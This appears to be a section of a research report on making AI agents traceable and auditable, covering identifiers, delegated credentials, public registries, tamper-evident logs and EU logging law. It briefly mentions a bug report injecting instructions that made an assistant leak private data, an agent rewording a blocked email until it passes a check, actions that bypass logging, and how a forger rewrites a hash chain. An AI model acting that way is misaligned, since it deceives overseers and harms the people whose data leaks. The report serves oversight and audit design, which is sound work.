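The protocol depends on vendors keeping logs, preserving the link between sessions and accounts, and searching honestly when an authorised body asks. Chocron and colleagues assume all of this. They exclude vendors that collude with the operator and agents that run entirely on the operator's own computers.

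## Would giving agents identifiers make them traceable?

Investigators can plant a canary only after they find an active agent, and then need vendors to search their logs. An agent identifier could save them both steps. It is a credential that shows which agent is acting and, in some designs, for whom. The agent would present it with each request and the receiving service would record it, so a victim would start with an identifier instead of an unexplained event. But every Bitcoin payment has carried identifiers since 2009, and investigators still need outside records to match them to names.

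### What does the identifier identify?

In an early proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues suggested giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, just as each aircraft has its own identity as well as a model number. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up information about it, and an investigator could find out whom to contact after an incident. Later designs identify other things, and what they identify determines how far an investigator can trace an agent's activity.

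| The identifier picks out | An investigator can | The investigator still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Ask the right vendor | Which of the vendor's customers was responsible |
| The running instance | Find the matching log | Who started it, unless the log shows the account |
| The operator | Contact, block or sue the operator | Who asked for this particular task |
| The user who delegated the task | Ask what the user wanted | Whether the agent did what the user asked |

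A model identifier would have helped Hugging Face's staff, who didn't know which vendor to ask. It would not help much to identify a scammer who uses the same popular model as millions of other customers.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends binding several of these together, along with the agent's wallet, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. But an operator can change some of these parts, for example by switching to another model, and keep the same identifier. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes software that computes a digest of the agent's instructions, model and tools. If the operator changes any of them after the agent is approved, the digest no longer matches.

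### A credential for both the user and the agent

Many agents act for a person by using that person's login, so the service records the agent's actions as the person's own. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) calls this impersonation. The paper, written for the OpenID Foundation, a group that develops login standards, recommends delegated credentials, which identify the user and the agent separately.

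Suppose Alice wants an agent to book a meeting room at work:

1. Alice signs in to her company's login server. The agent proves separately, with its own key, which program it is.
2. The server shows Alice what the agent wants to do, and she agrees.
3. The server gives the agent a token, which is a short text with the server's signature.
4. The agent sends the token to the calendar service with each request. The service checks the signature and the permissions, then records both names.

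A simplified token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | company login server | Who issued the token |
| sub | alice | The user who delegated the task |
| act | calendar-agent-17 | The agent that is acting |
| aud | calendar service | Where the agent may use the token |
| scope | read calendar, book rooms | What the agent may do |
| exp | 14:30 today | When the token stops working |

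If the agent books the wrong room, the log shows that calendar-agent-17 did it on Alice's behalf. If the agent had used her password, the log would show only Alice.

A token that identifies the agent helps an auditor inside the company more than it helps an outsider, because the agent sends the token only to the service it calls. Someone who receives a leaked email from an agent would still see an ordinary message. The mail provider would have a better record, but the recipient would need the provider's cooperation or a court order to see that record.

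The name "alice" is also only an account name. The company can trace it to a person because it knows its employees. South thinks existing standards work well within one organisation but may not be enough when agents move between organisations that don't share a login server.

An agent can also delegate to other agents. Alice's agent might ask a second agent to arrange lunch, and the second might ask a third to order it. The caterer would need to verify the whole chain of delegation back to Alice, not just the last agent's name. South describes two ways to do this. Each agent can ask a central server for a new token with narrower permissions, which makes cancellation easier but adds a delay. Or an agent can narrow its own token without contacting the server, but if Alice changes her mind, she has no sure way to cancel the tokens already passed on. Limiting how many times an agent can use each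 token would at least reduce the possible damage.

A delegation chain can be followed only if every service along the way requires a record of each delegation, whereas a Bitcoin payment always refers back to the earlier transactions that funded it.

### Ten agents on one key

Suppose a company gives ten customer-service agents the same key to its customer database. The database log shows that someone used the key to delete a customer's file, but it doesn't show who. It could have been any of the ten agents or anyone who had copied the key, because a plain key doesn't prove the identity of whoever presents it. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards institute NIST, explains this problem and adds that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

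The company can narrow the list if it kept a separate record of what each agent was doing at 14:02. Otherwise it can't tell whether anyone besides the ten agents was using the key. If it wants to stop the culprit immediately, it has to cancel the key, which stops all ten agents.

Bitcoin investigators more often deal with one person who has many addresses than with many people who share one. But an exchange's pooled wallet is much like a key shared by several agents, since outsiders see a single party and only the exchange's private books separate the customers. The exchange keeps careful books because it owes each customer money, while a company has no such reason to record which of its agents used a key.

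With ten keys, the log would identify the agent. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, argues that every agent also needs a liable owner, a person or team who answers for what it does. Service accounts, the logins that companies create for software, often have no designated owner. Kalyanasundaram cites an industry estimate that companies have about 144 non-human identities, such as service accounts and keys, for every human one.

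Separate keys don't help if somebody steals one, because the log will then point to the wrong party, just as the ledger does when a thief spends Alice's bitcoin. Agent credentials can at least limit the harm, since a token can expire within minutes and its issuer can often cancel it. Some systems also make the agent sign each request with a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. A thief who controls the agent's computer can still use both. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens.

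An attacker may not need to steal credentials to misuse an agent. According to Kalyanasundaram, security researchers showed in May 2025 that a malicious bug report on GitHub could make a connected AI assistant leak data from the user's private projects. A delegated token would have correctly identified the agent and the user, but the user had done nothing wrong. Narrower permissions could have limited the leak, but to find the attacker in a real case, an investigator would have to start with the account that posted the bug report.

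### Registries that anyone can join

A company can make its own agents use separate credentials, but it can't do that to a stranger's agent. ERC-8004, a standard for public registries on Ethereum and related ledgers, is meant for agents that have never dealt with each other. It has three parts, which Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number, which its owner can transfer to someone else. The entry can point to a file describing the agent's services, and it includes a wallet for payments.
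- The reputation registry collects ratings from people and programs that say they have used the agent.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. Nobody had launched it on the main networks the researchers studied by mid-May 2026.

The Ethereum website's page *AI agents* calls the identifiers "censorship-resistant", meaning that nobody can stop an operator from registering an agent. However, no one verifies the operator's identity, and the owner on record is just another ledger address. An investigator who looks up the owner must then find out who controls that address, as at the start of a Bitcoin investigation. The entry may still save some work, because it can connect the agent's wallet to its online services without any clustering.

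Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three ledgers from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
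| Share of rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most entries are therefore placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had never pointed to a file, and 446 bulk transactions created nearly half of the entries. Even the second row may overstate the number of working agents, since an owner can declare a service that doesn't run. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 identities across 26 networks, but that total is a poor measure of how many agents exist.

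The ratings are no better a guide to whom to trust. An owner can't rate their own agent from the address that owns it, but can from a new address. If an agent has ten ratings that average 88, two ratings of 100 will raise the average to 90, for about half a cent on Base. The registry also accepts ratings above 100 and below zero. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings. Users are meant to choose reviewers they trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that the systems for choosing them don't exist yet.

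To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers grouped addresses that were first funded by the same source. Clustering by shared funding can group strangers together, so the percentages may be too high, but other evidence supports the general picture. On each ledger, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. During the study, 93.8% of reviewers on Base never sent the type of payment that the x402 system uses for USDC.

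Because owners can transfer identities, someone could also buy an agent with a good reputation and misuse it. The ledger would record when each transfer happened, so an investigator could work out which address owned the identity at the time of the harm.

### Who vouches for the operator?

An identifier leads to a person only if someone has connected the two. Schemes called Know Your Agent try to make that connection by extending know-your-customer (KYC) checks to agents. In one scheme, KYAPay, the agent gets a signed token that combines verified identity information with payment details. The agent can use the token to open an account and pay in one step at a shop it has never used before. An investigator who traces a fraudulent order to the token can ask whoever verified the identity for the person's name.

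Quadri's KYA, one of the schemes called Know Your Agents, assumes that the operator is trustworthy. It can help a company supervise its own agents, but it isn't designed to expose a hostile operator.

*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes a much stricter system. Every request would carry an Agent-ID and an Owner-ID, and the Owner-ID would have to lead to a record of the owner's legal identity. Services that follow the design would refuse requests without an Owner-ID. The platform that registers the agent vouches for the connection to the owner, so the identifier is only as reliable as that platform's checks.

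The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has taken nearly the opposite approach by letting any program register with a tool's server and receive credentials automatically. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous users with no paper trail.

| Design | Who vouches for the operator | What a banned operator needs to start again |
|---|---|---|
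| Delegated token within a company | The company | Access to another employee's account |
| Automatic registration with a tool | Nobody | Another registration |
| ERC-8004 | Nobody | Another ledger transaction |
| KYAPay | Whoever verified the identity | Another verified identity |
| Hood's proposal | The registering platform | Another owner on record |

Getting another verified identity is harder than getting another Bitcoin address, but it is possible. Some of the stolen Bitfinex coins passed through accounts in false names.

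Operators with something to hide have little reason to register their agents. The anonymous operator of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer would have been unlikely to give it an identifier that led to a legal name. Services could refuse agents without identifiers, but they would first have to recognise them as agents. Some agents present themselves as ordinary browsers, and South considers it nearly impossible to distinguish an agent operating a person's browser from the person. To keep out every unidentified agent, a website might therefore have to ask its human visitors for identification too.

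South describes a more modest proposal, Web Bot Auth. The company that runs the agent platform signs each web request, and the website can verify the signature whatever network address the request came from. Sites could then admit signed agents while restricting other traffic that looks automated. The signature identifies the platform and not its customer, but an investigator would at least know which company to ask. A missing signature would not be evidence of wrongdoing, since many honest visitors wouldn't have one.

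### Where the standards stand

In early 2026, NIST (2026) asked for comments on a concept paper about how to identify agents, control what they may do and audit them. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, added a second post to the institute's series on the subject. But in mid-November the project's own page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still called it a "potential" project and asked the public to help decide its scope. (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" is the page's abbreviation for super intelligence.)

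In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops sign-in standards, announced a working group on agents. It also began work on agent payments, starting from designs by Google and Mastercard. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* outlines plans that include letting agents sign in for users without holding the users' passwords. In August, NIST said the alliance's work on credentials that tie an agent to a user was still in its "early phases".

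Proposals also go to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. These include Web Bot Auth and WIMSE. WIMSE would help programs identify themselves across different systems, and NIST lists it among emerging standards. Hood's proposal has less standing because it is one person's independent submission, and its May 2026 version expired on 27 November.

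These efforts are furthest along inside companies, where tracing is easiest. Companies can already use existing login standards to give their own agents separate credentials. A scammer's agent, however, operates on the open internet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that no central authority governs everyone there. It lists agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill.

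### Could identifiers expose ordinary users?

A permanent public identifier could make law-abiding people easier to follow than criminals. Suppose Alice's agent presents the same identifier to a pharmacy, a divorce lawyer and a newspaper. Any two of them could compare records and learn things about her that she had told only one of them. If the agent also paid from a wallet listed in a public registry, anyone who learned that the agent was hers could see its payments, including those from years earlier.

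Nakamoto advised Bitcoin users to keep changing their addresses, but some agent designs keep the same identifiers. Hood's design would send the same two with every request for as long as the agent operates. ERC-8004 also preserves old information, since a reviewer can mark a rating as withdrawn but cannot delete it. South acknowledges that the traceability that auditors need would also let others build detailed profiles of users.

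One reply is selective disclosure, which lets an agent prove a single fact without revealing the rest of its credential. For example, it could prove that it is authorised to see medical data without revealing whose agent it is. The service would check a mathematical proof that a trusted issuer had signed a credential containing that fact. Zcash relies on similar mathematics. South considers this promising but says fitting it into existing identity standards and regulations remains a significant challenge.

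Selective disclosure can also make tracing impossible. If nobody, including the issuer, can connect the proof to Alice, no one can identify her to a court when her agent does harm. Investigators faced the same obstacle with Tornado Cash.

A compromise is to give Alice's agent a different pseudonym at each service and let the issuer keep the list that connects them. The pharmacy and the newspaper couldn't match their records, but a court investigating a fraud at the pharmacy could order the issuer to identify the person behind that pseudonym. This has the same trade-off as a custodial mixer that keeps records, including the risk that somebody steals the list.

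Another way to protect privacy is to require identifiers less often. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers were most warranted where an AI system could have a large effect on the world, such as by making payments or contacting people. Under a rule limited to those activities, Alice's agent would need an identifier to buy her medicine or email her lawyer, but not to read the newspaper.

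## What must an agent's log contain for an audit to be possible?

If Alice's agent attaches an identifier to an email, the recipient can find out whose agent sent it. The identifier doesn't show what the agent read before writing the email or whether anyone approved it. An auditor has to get that information from the agent's log. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a log must meet before the auditor can reach a defensible verdict.

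Suppose a company's agent, which answers questions from suppliers, emails a supplier a spreadsheet containing customers' home addresses. The company lets the agent send customer data to outsiders only after a manager approves the message. A customer hears about the email and complains, so an auditor opens the log.

### From the action to the verdict

The auditor starts with what the agent did. A log might show that the agent called the customer database and then the email tool, but without the query, the recipient and the attachment, the auditor can't tell what left the company. Nian and colleagues therefore measure a log's coverage, the share of relevant actions it includes, and its fidelity, the share of necessary fields it records for each of those actions. A log that includes all ten relevant actions but records only two of the five necessary fields for each has 100% coverage and 40%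 fidelity.

The log must also cover the whole run, including retries, approvals and handovers. A policy check might block an agent's first draft of an email, and the agent might then reword it and try again. If the log contains only the final email, the auditor can't distinguish a routine message from one that the agent reworded until it passed the check. A log that covers nine of a run's ten phases may lack one step or a thousand, so the percentage of phases covered may not show how much is missing. The auditor also may not know whether a phase is missing from the log or never took place. Software could mark the start and end of every phase, but Nian and colleagues consider this an open problem.

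Next, the auditor needs the right fields in the log to decide whether the agent broke the company's rule. The auditor must also establish who was responsible. The agent that sent the email may have been working for another agent, and an add-on skill may have chosen the spreadsheet. If the log identifies only the sending agent, the company may fix that agent and leave the faulty skill in use. A delegated credential would show who authorised the agent, but not what happened during the rest of the run.

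Finally, the auditor has to know whether anyone has changed the log. The company might want to hide a missing approval, and an intruder might want to hide a break-in. The other four conditions depend on this one, integrity, because the auditor can't rely on even a complete and detailed log if someone could have rewritten it.

### One missing field

Two versions of the log show how much can depend on a single field:

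| Field | Log without an approval field | Log with an approval field |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:03 | 14:03 |
| Action | Send email | Send email |
| Recipient | Supplier | Supplier |
| Type of data | Customer addresses | Customer addresses |
| Approved by | No such field | Blank |

If the company's software fills in the approval field whenever a manager approves an email, a blank field means that nobody approved the email and the agent broke the rule. If the log has no such field, the auditor can't tell whether a manager approved the email. Nian and colleagues call the rule undecidable in this case, rather than obeyed or broken.

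They also prove that a rule is undecidable if any field it needs is missing from every entry that could supply it, however many other events the log contains. In this case, the rule needs the recipient, the type of data and the approval. The approval doesn't have to appear in the entry for the email, since a separate entry for the manager's decision would do. The result is a little too strict for some cases. If the recipient had been an employee, the auditor could have cleared the agent without the approval field, because the rule covers only outsiders.

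A company can check for this problem before anything goes wrong by listing the fields each of its rules requires. If its log had the fields needed to check 15 of 20 rules, the company would know which five to fix. But this works only for rules that a program can check. A rule against disclosing "information that could identify the customer" requires someone to read the email and judge it, and Nian and colleagues don't offer a way to automate that. They also don't say how high a log should score on any of their measures before an auditor can rely on it.

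### Could today's agents pass?

Nian and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence, some more directly relevant to audits than others. The first comes from Agent Audit, a program that looks for security flaws in an agent's code without running it. In six well-known open-source projects, it reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

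The researchers argue that an agent with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but they counted security flaws and did not examine the logs. The count may also include false alarms, since only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, the program for running agents, it produced 680 findings and automatically classified 615 of them as probable false positives. Most of those concerned permissions that OpenClaw grants on purpose, so the false-positive rate may be lower for other software. To find out how many agents could pass an audit, researchers would need to run them and try to audit the results.

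The evidence on delay is better. Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs and checks it against the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record of the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of the calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the difference. These figures don't include the time a person takes to review a held call, which could be hours.

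Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers chose, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 harmless calls a day would trigger about 12 false alarms. Aegis's records meet four of the five conditions fairly well. They are weakest on responsibility, because they identify the agent that made the call but not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

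Implicit execution tracing is a method for cases where the log is missing. Each agent's software uses a secret key to slightly bias the agent's choice of words. Readers don't notice the bias, but an auditor with the keys can use it to estimate which agent wrote which passage of a shared document. In tests with four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. In a harder test, which removed all the agents' identifiers, its agent-level score was only 21.5% to 24.5%, though the other methods scored no more than 4.2%.

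This method could help the auditor identify which of the company's agents wrote the email to the supplier. It couldn't show whether a manager approved the email, because the approval left no trace in the text. The company must also have installed the method beforehand, and the researchers haven't tested it against someone trying to remove the signal.

The same research group built all three tools, and nobody has yet used them together to audit one deployed system from start to finish.

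### Linking the entries

Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of a log on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, the system prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries but doesn't link them cryptographically. At level 2, a hash chain links the entries. At level 3, a digital signature also protects them.

Like a Bitcoin block, each entry in a hash chain contains a digest of the one before it, a short code that changes if the text changes. Here is a chain for the email, with invented digests much shorter than real ones:

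| Entry | What it records | Digest of the previous entry | Its own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads customer records | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent attaches customer addresses to an email | 7c1e | a904 |
| 3 | Manager approves the email | a904 | 3f6b |
| 4 | Email tool sends it to the supplier | 3f6b | d258 |

If someone changes entry 2 to "Agent attaches a price list", its digest changes too, perhaps to 51d0, but entry 3 still contains the old digest, a904. An auditor who recomputes the digests will find the mismatch.

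A careful forger would also update entry 3 to contain 51d0. That changes the digest of entry 3, so the forger has to update entry 4 as well, which changes the chain's final digest. The new chain is consistent, and the auditor can detect the forgery only by comparing the new final digest with a copy of d258 that the forger couldn't reach. Deleting entry 4 is even easier, because the first three entries still form a valid chain.

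Signing a log keeps an intruder who doesn't have the signing key from changing it undetected, but the company can change its own log and sign it again. Nian and colleagues describe level 3 as allowing outsiders to verify a log without relying on the original system. An outsider can check the signature, but if the company holds the key, the signature shows only that the company approves of this version. Signing a log late doesn't help much either, because someone may have changed it before it was signed.

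### The action that nobody wrote down

If the agent also sent the spreadsheet to a second supplier, using a script that bypassed the logging software, the log would still have four entries and every link would match. A hash chain protects only the entries in the log, so it can't reveal an action that was never logged. On a public ledger, by contrast, a payment doesn't happen unless the ledger records it.

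Agents can bypass their logs without anyone intending it. In OpenClaw's skills marketplace, a scan found an add-on that downloaded code from an outside website and ran it immediately. That code could take actions that no protected record would capture.

Companies can get closer to a ledger's completeness by recording actions at the tool boundary, the point where an agent's request becomes an action. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a design that checks each request before it runs, monitors it while it runs, audits it afterwards, and can pass difficult cases to a person. In 50 simulated runs of a purchasing task, the agent never broke a hard rule, provided the checks were exact. A second program can check the record to confirm which rules applied to each action and what happened. But this guarantee covers only "every action recorded in the trace", so the audit misses any action that bypasses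 the tool boundary.

The company can make that harder by giving the mailbox password only to the checkpoint. The agent then has to ask the checkpoint to send each email, and the checkpoint can log the email before sending it. If the computer crashes in between, the log will contain an email that may not have been sent, which is a safer error than a sent email with no entry. The company would also have to close every other route, including any command line that lets the agent run its own programs. That would make the agent less useful, which is likely to matter more than 8.3 milliseconds. An outside auditor also still has to trust the company not to open another route.

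Signed receipts reduce the need for that trust by involving the other party. Each time the mail provider accepts a message from the agent, it could return a signed, numbered receipt with the time and a digest of the message. If the company shows the auditor receipts 17 and 19, the auditor can ask about number 18. The company could hide an email only if the provider helped or made a mistake. But every mail provider, payment service and website would need to support the receipts and manage signing keys. Receipts also wouldn't cover an action that involves nobody else, such as deleting a file on the company's own computer.

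The company sends its latest digest every minute to an outside witness, which stores it with the time. If the company later rewrites an entry, its chain will no longer lead to the digest the witness holds, so an auditor can detect the change. At 32 bytes each, a day's digests take up about 46 kilobytes, and they reveal nothing about the log's contents. The auditor has to trust the witness not to replace its copy, so a cautious company could use several witnesses. None of them can tell whether the company left out an email before it computed the digest.

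A public transparency log lets anyone read the witness's record. Websites already depend on such logs. Companies that issue website certificates, which confirm a site's identity, submit them to public logs, and anyone can search those logs for certificates issued in their name. The operator can prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one by supplying about 20 digests. The operator can also prove that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. These proofs help only if somebody checks them and if people compare what the operator has shown each of them.

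A certificate log needs browser enforcement as well as publication to be complete. Major browsers generally reject a new certificate that comes without evidence of logging, so an issuer gains little by leaving one out. An agent log could work the same way if mail providers refused an agent's email without proof that its digest was in a public log. An unrecorded email would then have no effect, much like an unrecorded Bitcoin payment. But providers would have to agree to this and be able to recognise an agent's email. Even then, an operator could submit a digest and later refuse to reveal the email's text.

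| Method | Can it expose an omitted email? | Main cost | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording at the tool boundary | It prevents the omission, if the agent has no other route | A more restricted agent | The company |
| Signed receipts | Yes, if the auditor sees a gap or gets the provider's records | Every provider has to take part | The mail provider |
| Outside witness | No, it exposes only later changes | Very little | The witness |
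| Public transparency log | Only if mail providers refuse unlogged emails | Agreement among providers, and public information about how active the agent is | Whoever checks the log |

The methods work best together. With a checkpoint and a witness, a company would have to falsify an entry before the witness received its digest, and receipts could still expose the false entry. Combining the methods is feasible among a few companies with a shared contract. Reid and colleagues point out that when several organisations' agents share an environment, no organisation can control the whole system alone. A company can then insist on a checkpoint for its own agents but has to negotiate over anyone else's. Nian and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of how several companies could reach a joint verdict when each has only part of the record.

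### What does European law require?

The EU's AI Act will require "high-risk" AI systems to keep logs, but this requirement doesn't apply yet. High-risk systems include certain regulated products and systems used in listed areas such as biometrics and employment. The requirement would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not one that answers suppliers' questions.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

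| High-risk system | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Used in a listed area | From 2 December 2027 |
| A regulated product, or a safety component of one | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market by the relevant date | Generally only after a significant change in its design |
| Intended for use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already on the market |

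The main duty in the European Commission's *Article 12* is that a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and supervise its operation. The article doesn't list approvals, tool calls or prompts, and it doesn't mention protection against tampering. A company could therefore keep an automatic log that doesn't record approvals, and whether that log was adequate would depend on which events count as relevant for that system.

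The EU AI Act's requirement that logs identify people appears only in the third paragraph of Article 12, which is limited to the remote biometric identification systems in point 1(a) of Annex III (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex III*). One of the European Commission's examples of such a system is software that finds public figures in a broadcaster's archive by comparing faces with a database. Some compliance guides suggest that every high-risk system's log must name people. Compliance Kit's *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)* includes "identification of the natural persons reviewing the results" in a general list of mandatory entries. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a page still under development, lists the people involved in human oversight as a minimum requirement.

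Even for those systems, the log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, and the input that produced a match, but the only people it must identify are those who verify the results. Article 12 therefore does little to help identify the person behind an unknown agent.

The Act also requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets this minimum for "deployers", which are roughly the operators of agents. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the same minimum for "providers", the companies that develop a system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so an operator need not obtain the model vendor's records. By comparison, a provider must keep a system's technical documentation available for ten years,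 according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*.

### The Singapore Consensus

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask for much more detailed logs in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One of the ten principles in its companion report on agents is auditability, which means that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did and decided, during a run and afterwards.

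The report assigns different parts of the logging to different companies. Developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, and give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. They should also record the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. That influence may be the hardest thing to record, since Young found that models often don't mention what changed their answers. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own use and protect the records from tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the agents' records consistent.

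Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators are converging on logs that are "automatic, tamper-evident, and comprehensive enough" to reconstruct an agent's decisions. They describe Article 12 as the most explicit legal version of the logging duty, but it clearly requires only that logging be automatic. It requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, which may fall well short of a full reconstruction. Current practice can be narrow too. The report's example of tamper-evident logging already in use is an Alibaba Cloud service that records changes to agents' credentials. In the supplier case, such a record might show which credential the agent had, but not what it put in the email.

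### Who may read the log, and for how long?

The log of the supplier email has to contain the customers' addresses to show exactly what the agent sent, so it is a second copy of the leaked data. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's guidance that logs need their own protection, because they may contain sensitive tool settings and whatever users typed, which can make them targets for attackers. A company that published its agent's log to prove its honesty would leak the addresses again, to more people.

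An auditor can still answer some questions from a redacted log. If the log replaces each address with the words "customer address", the auditor can see that the agent sent customer data and check for an approval. But the company can no longer use the log to work out which customers to warn. The auditor also has to trust the software that applied the labels, since a spreadsheet of customer data would look harmless if it were mislabelled.

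Deleting old entries breaks a simple hash chain. A company can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its digest in the chain. When it deletes the text, the digest remains and every link still matches. The company should add a random number to each text before computing the digest. Otherwise, someone who suspects that the agent emailed a particular person could compute the digest of that guess and see if it matches.

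If the company keeps the random number, an auditor can later confirm that the supplier's copy of the email matches the log, even after the company has deleted its own copy. If the company also deletes the number, outsiders can no longer test their guesses, but the auditor can't confirm the match either. Nian and colleagues call such techniques promising but acknowledge that they haven't shown which ones would protect privacy and still leave enough evidence for an audit.

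How long to keep the text depends partly on the law. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls the Act's six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for companies' retention schedules. But the Act lets other laws override that minimum, especially data protection law, which generally forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

Keeping logs for six months can be too short for incidents that nobody notices at first. One of the intrusions that Anthropic found in August 2026 took place in January, so a log from that day might already have been deleted if the company had kept it only for the six-month minimum. Cryptocurrency investigators have often needed years, as in the Bitfinex case.

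A company could keep different parts of the log for different periods. It might delete the text of ordinary emails after six months, keep the time, recipient, type of data and approval for several years, and keep the digests indefinitely. If someone complained, it would stop deleting anything related to the complaint. An auditor who arrived two years later could still check whether a manager had approved the email to the supplier, but would have to ask the supplier which addresses were in it.

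## Where could identity checks be required, as they are at exchanges?

Even a complete log leads only to an account, so an investigator still needs someone who knows who owns it. In cryptocurrency cases that is usually an exchange, because the law requires exchanges to identify their customers. AI agents depend on several kinds of businesses that governments could ask to do the same.

### How exchanges came to know their customers

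American exchanges acquired this duty without a new law. In March 2013 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) explained how its existing rules applied to virtual currency. Under those rules, a money transmitter is anyone who accepts dollars, or a substitute for them, from one person and passes the value to another (FinCEN, 2013). A business that exchanged bitcoin for dollars therefore had to register, keep records and report to the government, but someone who spent their own bitcoin on goods did not. American exchanges had been subject to these duties for several years when investigators asked Coinbase about Richard Gratkowski.

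When a customer such as Erin opens an account, the exchange checks her identity, usually against a document. If her payments later look like the proceeds of crime, the exchange must file a suspicious-activity report with a government agency, generally without telling her, so investigators can learn about a payment that no victim has reported.

Another duty, the travel rule, covers transfers between companies. Suppose Alice sends bitcoin from her exchange to Bob's account at a different one. The ledger records the transfer without their names, so Alice's exchange separately sends Bob's exchange details that identify them both. An investigator who asks either company about the transfer can get both names without clustering any addresses.

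FinCEN issued the rule for ordinary money in 1995, before Bitcoin existed, according to King & Spalding's *Fake It Till You Make It*. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended its standards to cryptocurrency businesses in October 2018 and added detailed requirements in June 2019. Governments then have to write the standards into their own law. FATF is still changing the underlying standard for payments. In June 2025 it agreed to strengthen the rules on what information accompanies a cross-border payment, and it expects all countries to apply the changes by the end of 2030, according to *FATF Consultation on Payment Transparency Guidance* (2026).

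### How well does the travel rule work?

Most governments that answer FATF's yearly survey now have a travel rule for cryptocurrency. FATF (2026) gives these figures:

| Survey | Governments that answered | Had passed a travel rule law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 90 | 35 | 39% |
| 2024 | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 2025 | 117 | 85 | 73% |
| 2026 | 109 | 91 | 83% |

The latest increase is smaller than it looks, because only six more governments reported a law while eight fewer answered the question. The answers are also self-reported. Of the world's 205 jurisdictions, 58 did not respond to the 2026 survey at all, and FATF assumes that they have made no progress. The 91 with a law are 44% of all 205, although some of the others ban cryptocurrency businesses.

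By April 2026, FATF and its regional partners had independently assessed 149 jurisdictions, and only 43 (29%) met or mostly met the requirement that includes the travel rule. That requirement also covers other safeguards, and some assessments may predate recent laws, so the gap between 83% and 29% doesn't mean that governments lied.

Passing a law also doesn't guarantee enforcement. Of the 91 governments with a travel rule, 55 (60%) had not yet issued findings or taken any other supervisory action over it, though FATF's summary describes this as "almost half". This figure can overstate the gap in enforcement because it gives a tiny state the same weight as the United States. FATF estimates that about 97% of the cryptocurrency market is in a group of jurisdictions it tracks separately, so enforcement there matters far more than the overall count.

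The travel rule works only if there is a company at each end of a transfer. If Bob keeps his coins in his own software, no company receives Alice's details or has to check his. A transfer between two self-held wallets involves no exchange. Of 66 governments that rated the risk of such direct transfers, 58 called it high. But only 31 of 133 governments collect figures on them, and FATF could not give a reliable total because companies' data differed so much.

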